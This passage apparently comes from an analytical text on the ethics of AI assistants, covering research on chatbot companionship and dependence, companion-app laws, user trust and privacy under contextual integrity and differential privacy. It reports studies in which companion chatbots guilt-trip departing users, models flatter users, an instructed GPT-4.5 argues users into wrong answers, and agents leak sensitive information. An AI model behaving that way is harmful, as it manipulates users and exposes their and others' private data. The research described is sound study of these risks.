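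People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less social at the end of the trial. The researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the other way round. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was responsible. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more emotional dependence than a free choice of topics was, so keeping conversations impersonal wasn't a safeguard.

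Surveys of people who already use companions show a similar association. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner". More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Among people whose main purpose was companionship, the association with lower well-being was stronger for those who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them more.

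People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and the researchers found no sign that this companionship made up for the lower well-being associated with having few close ties. Because they surveyed each person only once, they could not tell whether unhappy people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people unhappier, or both.

A follow-up by largely the same team adds only a little evidence about cause and effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and sustained engagement was associated with slightly lower well-being. Spending less time with people in person accounted for most of this association. But the researchers measured that time only in the second survey,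 so they cannot show that chatbots displaced human company. Heavy users were also less likely to take the second survey.

About a quarter of those who did return had stopped using the chatbots. People who had mainly wanted companionship were no more likely than others to have continued. This is some evidence that companions aren't especially hard to leave, although the survey couldn't show how painful leaving had been.

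*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies and reports that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that people's involvement varied widely. These findings fit the chapter's scale better than they fit claims of an addiction epidemic, but they do not show how many people are at the dependent end.

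Developers don't yet have a standard way to run the recommended tests for dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of problematic AI use by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, notes that studies have multiplied without a common framework. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are using court documents and simulated conversations to find out how ordinary chatbot use turns into unhealthy attachment (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They hope developers will eventually be able to run such simulations before releasing a product.

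### Laws and product design

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and must remind users that they aren't talking to a human, including at least every three hours in a long conversation. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, as well as a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours to take a break.

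Most of these duties concern disclosure and emergencies, but someone who knows their companion is software and isn't in crisis can still become dependent on it. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted reward schemes that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that provision. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 were closer to chapter 11's recommendation. They would have prohibited providers from designing products to addict users or replace social contact.

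Some companion apps have done what the chapter advises against. In 2025, De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to popular apps, the chatbot tried to keep them there more than a third of the time, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies made people stay longer, often out of curiosity or annoyance.

Google DeepMind had adopted stricter rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot it described in 2022. The rules barred Sparrow from claiming a human identity, a body or feelings, and from building a relationship with the user. Two years later, Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the four models that Ibrahim and colleagues found validating users in more than half of their messages. A rule against claiming to be human would not prevent this, because a model can praise and agree with users without claiming to be human.

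## When trust is justified and what an assistant may disclose

People who confide in an assistant are also trusting the company that runs it. In chapter 12 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Arianna Manzini and three co-authors ask when such trust is justified. In chapter 13, Andrew Trask and five co-authors consider what should happen to the information that trusting users share.

### Cognitive and emotional trust

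Chapter 12 borrows a definition of trust from management research. Trusting someone means accepting that their actions could harm you because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Trust is also specific to a task, so a person might trust an assistant to convert a recipe but not to choose a mortgage.

Cognitive trust comes from judging how competent and dependable someone is, while emotional trust comes from personal ties that make relying on them comfortable. A user may stop checking an assistant's arithmetic because it has been right for a month, or because the assistant is friendly and remembers their daughter's name. The chapter cites a review in which warm, responsive behaviour compensated for low reliability, so emotional trust may persist despite evidence that should weaken cognitive trust.

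Trust in an assistant is calibrated when it matches what the assistant can do and whose interests it serves. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on industrial automation, where trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, someone who trusts a trustworthy assistant because they like its voice is right only by luck, and their trust is not calibrated.

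Trust can be too low as well as too high. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues develop the chapter's argument in a conference paper, *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024). They warn that distrust may be concentrated among older people, or in communities that earlier technologies put at a disadvantage. Those groups could then miss out on useful services.

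### What users trust, and whom

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" distinguishes trust in the assistant from trust in its developer. It also distinguishes two types of trust. Competence trust is the belief that the trusted party can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that it has the right motives and commitments towards the user.

| | Competence trust | Alignment trust |
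|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | A user lets it manage their money and lacks the expertise to notice bad advice | A user assumes that a medical assistant is committed to their health, but it learned from an online forum where non-experts discuss illness |
| **Developer** | A disabled user assumes that the company knows how to build a safe aid to independent living | A user assumes that the company wants them to have the holiday that suits them best |

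The chapter covers the developer's competence only briefly, and Manzini and colleagues discuss it more fully in the conference paper. They argue that an assistant can be trustworthy only if its developer has the skill to make it capable and the skill, motives and commitments to align it with users' interests.

The holiday example shows why the developer matters. A user thinks of their assistant as a trusted friend who books trips to suit their tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access. The assistant is working as designed, and the hotel may be pleasant. Nothing in the conversation or the booking would reveal that the user has misjudged the developer.

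The line between the two types of trust is less clear in the medical example. The authors treat the unsafe advice as accidental misalignment, but a patient could just as well call it incompetence. Alignment trust may also be easy to gain. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites earlier work in which people trusted AI agents more when the agents' values seemed similar to their own. An assistant that repeats its user's opinions could gain trust this way even if its developer has made no commitment to that user.

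### Trusting a machine or relying on it

Some philosophers think that talk of trusting AI is a category error. They argue that relying on something means predicting its behaviour from its record, as people do with a car, while trusting someone also means believing something about their motives or commitments, which machines lack. *Keep Trusting* recounts that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense". Stamatiou and Karakonstantis likewise argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that the language of trust is misplaced for voice assistants.

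Manzini and her co-authors accept that an assistant cannot literally betray anyone, but they still use the word for two reasons. Many users experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know the assistant is software, and that experience makes them vulnerable. People can also trust a machine indirectly, by trusting those who built and tested it.

The conference paper adds that reliance presupposes regular behaviour, which complex AI systems often lack, and that uncertainty is part of trust. This last argument is weaker than the others, because the weather is also uncertain and nobody trusts it in the philosophers' sense.

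*Caveat usor* (2023) takes a middle position. It accepts that some forms of trust require motives that AI lacks, but holds that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether something is doing its job. This sense fits the danger in the holiday example well, since the user has stopped asking who benefits from the booking.

The objection is still useful in practice because it draws attention to the people behind the machine and makes it harder for a company to use the label "trustworthy" without justification. Manzini and colleagues also distinguish trust from confidence. A patient may know nothing about a surgeon's motives and still have confidence in a hospital because of professional rules, certificates and laws. They report a philosophical argument that such assurances are a better basis than trust for dealing with a party whose interests may conflict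 with one's own.

### Whether reliance follows accuracy

Researchers usually test calibration by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations and always disagreed with the participant in the fifth.

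In the third experiment, 203 students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Some students had been told the right answer after each of the four earlier conversations. Among them, the model persuaded 67% if it had been right all four times and 21% if it had been wrong all four times. Among students who had not been told, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

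Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% of them still adopted its answer to the final question, which participants were unsure about. They also thought it about equally likely that the assistant was making honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. In the chapter's terms, they could not tell a failure of competence from a failure of alignment.

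The researchers had told the models which answers to defend, so the experiments do not show how often ordinary assistants mislead people. Participants earned nothing for being right, and five short chats are a poor substitute for months of use. But people probably get less feedback in daily life than they did in the laboratory, since a traveller, for example, never sees the hotels that the assistant left out.

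### Three levels of remedy

If users cannot judge an assistant from their own experience, somebody else has to supply the evidence. Chapter 12 recommends action at three levels.

The first is the design of the assistant. Developers should test how people interact with it as well as what it can do, look for features that inspire misplaced trust, and keep monitoring it after release. The authors would not remove every humanlike feature, since a friendly tutor may help a child persevere with calculus without giving a false impression of its abilities. But design is not enough, because large models can behave in ways that nobody predicted and developers cannot foresee every use. Good design also cannot guarantee that the company will properly handle the intimate information the assistant gathers.

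The second level is organisational practice. A company can publish its principles, set up review bodies, have teams independent of the builders test the product, and document what the assistant should and should not be used for. But incentives to follow through are weak, because signing up to a principle improves a company's reputation at once, while breaking it often does the company little harm. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" gives the examples of tobacco companies, which misled customers about smoking, and Volkswagen, which misled them about emissions. Companies may also have legitimate reasons to keep some safety information secret.

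At the third level, regulators, auditors and civil society groups check companies' claims, hold the companies to account and give users a way to seek redress. It can be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, because one company may build the underlying model and another the assistant. The model's developer cannot anticipate every application, and the assistant's developer may not have full access to the model. Outsiders also depend on developers to run tests and keep records worth inspecting.

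In the holiday example, the developer could label paid placements and publish its ranking rules. An auditor could then compare real bookings with those that an unpaid ranking would have produced. A user who had seen the results would have less need to trust that the company has good intentions. This illustrates the claim in "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" that evidence can largely replace direct trust in some cases.

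The replacement is only partial. Testers who find no fault have not proved that there is none, and Manzini and colleagues describe documentation as a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof. Most users will never read a technical report, so they will rely on an auditor or a regulator, which moves some of their trust to a party with less to gain from deceiving them.

### From confiding to contextual integrity

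Someone who trusts an assistant to be on their side may tell it about a debt, a symptom or a partner's illness. Familiar expectations govern what a friend does with such information, but an assistant may keep a record of it. A thief or an unpatched security flaw could expose a record on the user's device. If the record is on a company's servers, the user depends on the company's security, and a court may order the company to hand it over.

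In the early 2000s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, which judges privacy by whether information flows according to the norms of its context. A patient's medical history may properly go to a team of doctors the patient has never met, but not to the patient's colleagues. Older theories treat information as either private or public, with its owner controlling access. They don't account well for cameras in public streets, because the people recorded are already in plain view.

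*PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls contextual integrity the de facto standard framework for reasoning about such expectations. It lists five features of any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender passes it on).

Trask and his co-authors give an example of oversharing in which two assistants are choosing a restaurant for their users. One explains that it must be within walking distance of a sexual health clinic, because its user's partner has an appointment there just beforehand. The other assistant needs only the location, so the first could have asked for a table in that part of town. Instead, it disclosed information about someone who is not taking part in the conversation and who presumably told the user in confidence.

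Undersharing is the opposite failure. Suppose an assistant detects that its user has collapsed and calls an ambulance, but withholds the user's location and relevant medical history. The information is again about health, but this time the ambulance crew needs it to help the user.

A rule against ever sharing health information would prevent the mistake in the restaurant case but cause the one in the case of the unconscious person. Asking the user first would help with the restaurant, but someone who is unconscious can't answer. Even in the restaurant case, the user's permission would not fully settle the matter, because the secret is the partner's. Contextual integrity protects people who never agreed to use the assistant, while a system based on users' consent does not.

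### Inferences, memories and disputed norms

An assistant can also reveal things that nobody told it. Language models can infer a person's gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation from that person's writing. Such an inference may feel intrusive if it is correct, or spread a falsehood if it is wrong. The chapter raises but does not answer the questions of whether an assistant may pass on inferences at all, how much evidence it would need, and how it should signal that it is guessing.

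Memory makes the problem harder, because facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third, the user comes across a directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list, the assistant might mention the counselling.

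The researchers invented 288 cases in which only the combined sessions gave the secret away. They tested six memory systems with one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts that weren't needed. The model stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it could read the whole history. Larger models may do better or worse. But a filter that checks each fact as the assistant stores it would not catch this kind of disclosure, because no single fact reveals the secret.

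Contextual integrity also assumes there are norms to follow. People who have been mistreated by the police may not think it harmless to share their details with the emergency services. Within a family, abuse or addiction can change what one member may safely know about another. Trask and his co-authors recommend ongoing surveys of what people consider appropriate, and assistants that recognise uncertainty and leave difficult decisions to the user.

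### Tests of discretion

*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to build these ideas into software. The assistants filled in 14 kinds of online form for invented people, using 51 types of personal information. Eight raters judged which details each form needed. They often disagreed, and the researchers had to leave many combinations of detail and form marked "unsure".

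The simplest assistant, based on Google's Gemini Ultra, decided what to share while filling in the form. It filled in 21% of the fields it should have left blank and correctly completed 79% of those it should have filled. Adding a separate supervisor that gave only a yes-or-no decision on each flow of information cut the first figure to 3% and raised the second to 82%. When the supervisor described each flow in terms of contextual integrity before deciding whether to allow it, the figures were 1% and 86%. Most of the improvement in privacy therefore came from separating the decision to share from the task of filling in the form.

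Agents that move between email, calendars and documents have a harder task. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks in simulated applications. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager a sensitive background-check record that the update did not require. The agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. The researchers had worded the instructions to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, so these are not rates for everyday use.

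On average, agents leaked credit-card information in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. They protected information that is generally considered sensitive much better than details that are sensitive only in a particular context. The benchmark covers only oversharing, so an agent that withheld everything would get a perfect privacy score, even if it withheld information needed in a medical emergency.

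### Input privacy, output privacy and the cost of noise

An assistant that is discreet with other people may still pass everything to its developer, who may want to use conversations to train new models. Chapter 13 distinguishes two protections. Input privacy means that someone can process a person's information without obtaining a reusable copy. One method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data while it stays encrypted. Output privacy means that nobody can work out a system's input data from its outputs, for example by getting a model to reproduce a social security number from its training text. A developer can provide either protection without the other. For example, it could train a model on encrypted messages that the model might later repeat, or let employees read the messages used to train a model that never repeats them.

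The best-known approach to output privacy is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include that person, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, whichever of the two datasets comes first,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

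A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and some outcome has a probability of 1% without a person's data. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the probability with their data is at most about 1.105%. The limit would be about 2.7% if ε were 1, and above 100% if ε were 10, which is no protection for that outcome.

Developers usually add the noise during training, although the chapter loosely describes it as added to the data. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model to fit that example better. The program scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, so that no example has too much influence. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients and uses the result to update the model.

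Both steps make the model less useful. Clipping reduces the influence of the examples the model would have learned most from, and noise obscures patterns that occur only a few times, such as a rare illness or an unusual turn of phrase. Because one user may contribute thousands of messages, a guarantee that covers each message separately is much weaker than one that covers everything the person contributed, but the stronger guarantee requires more noise or more users. Even that guarantee covers only what the model learned in training, so it would not stop an assistant from reading about the clinic appointment in its user's calendar and mentioning it while booking the restaurant.
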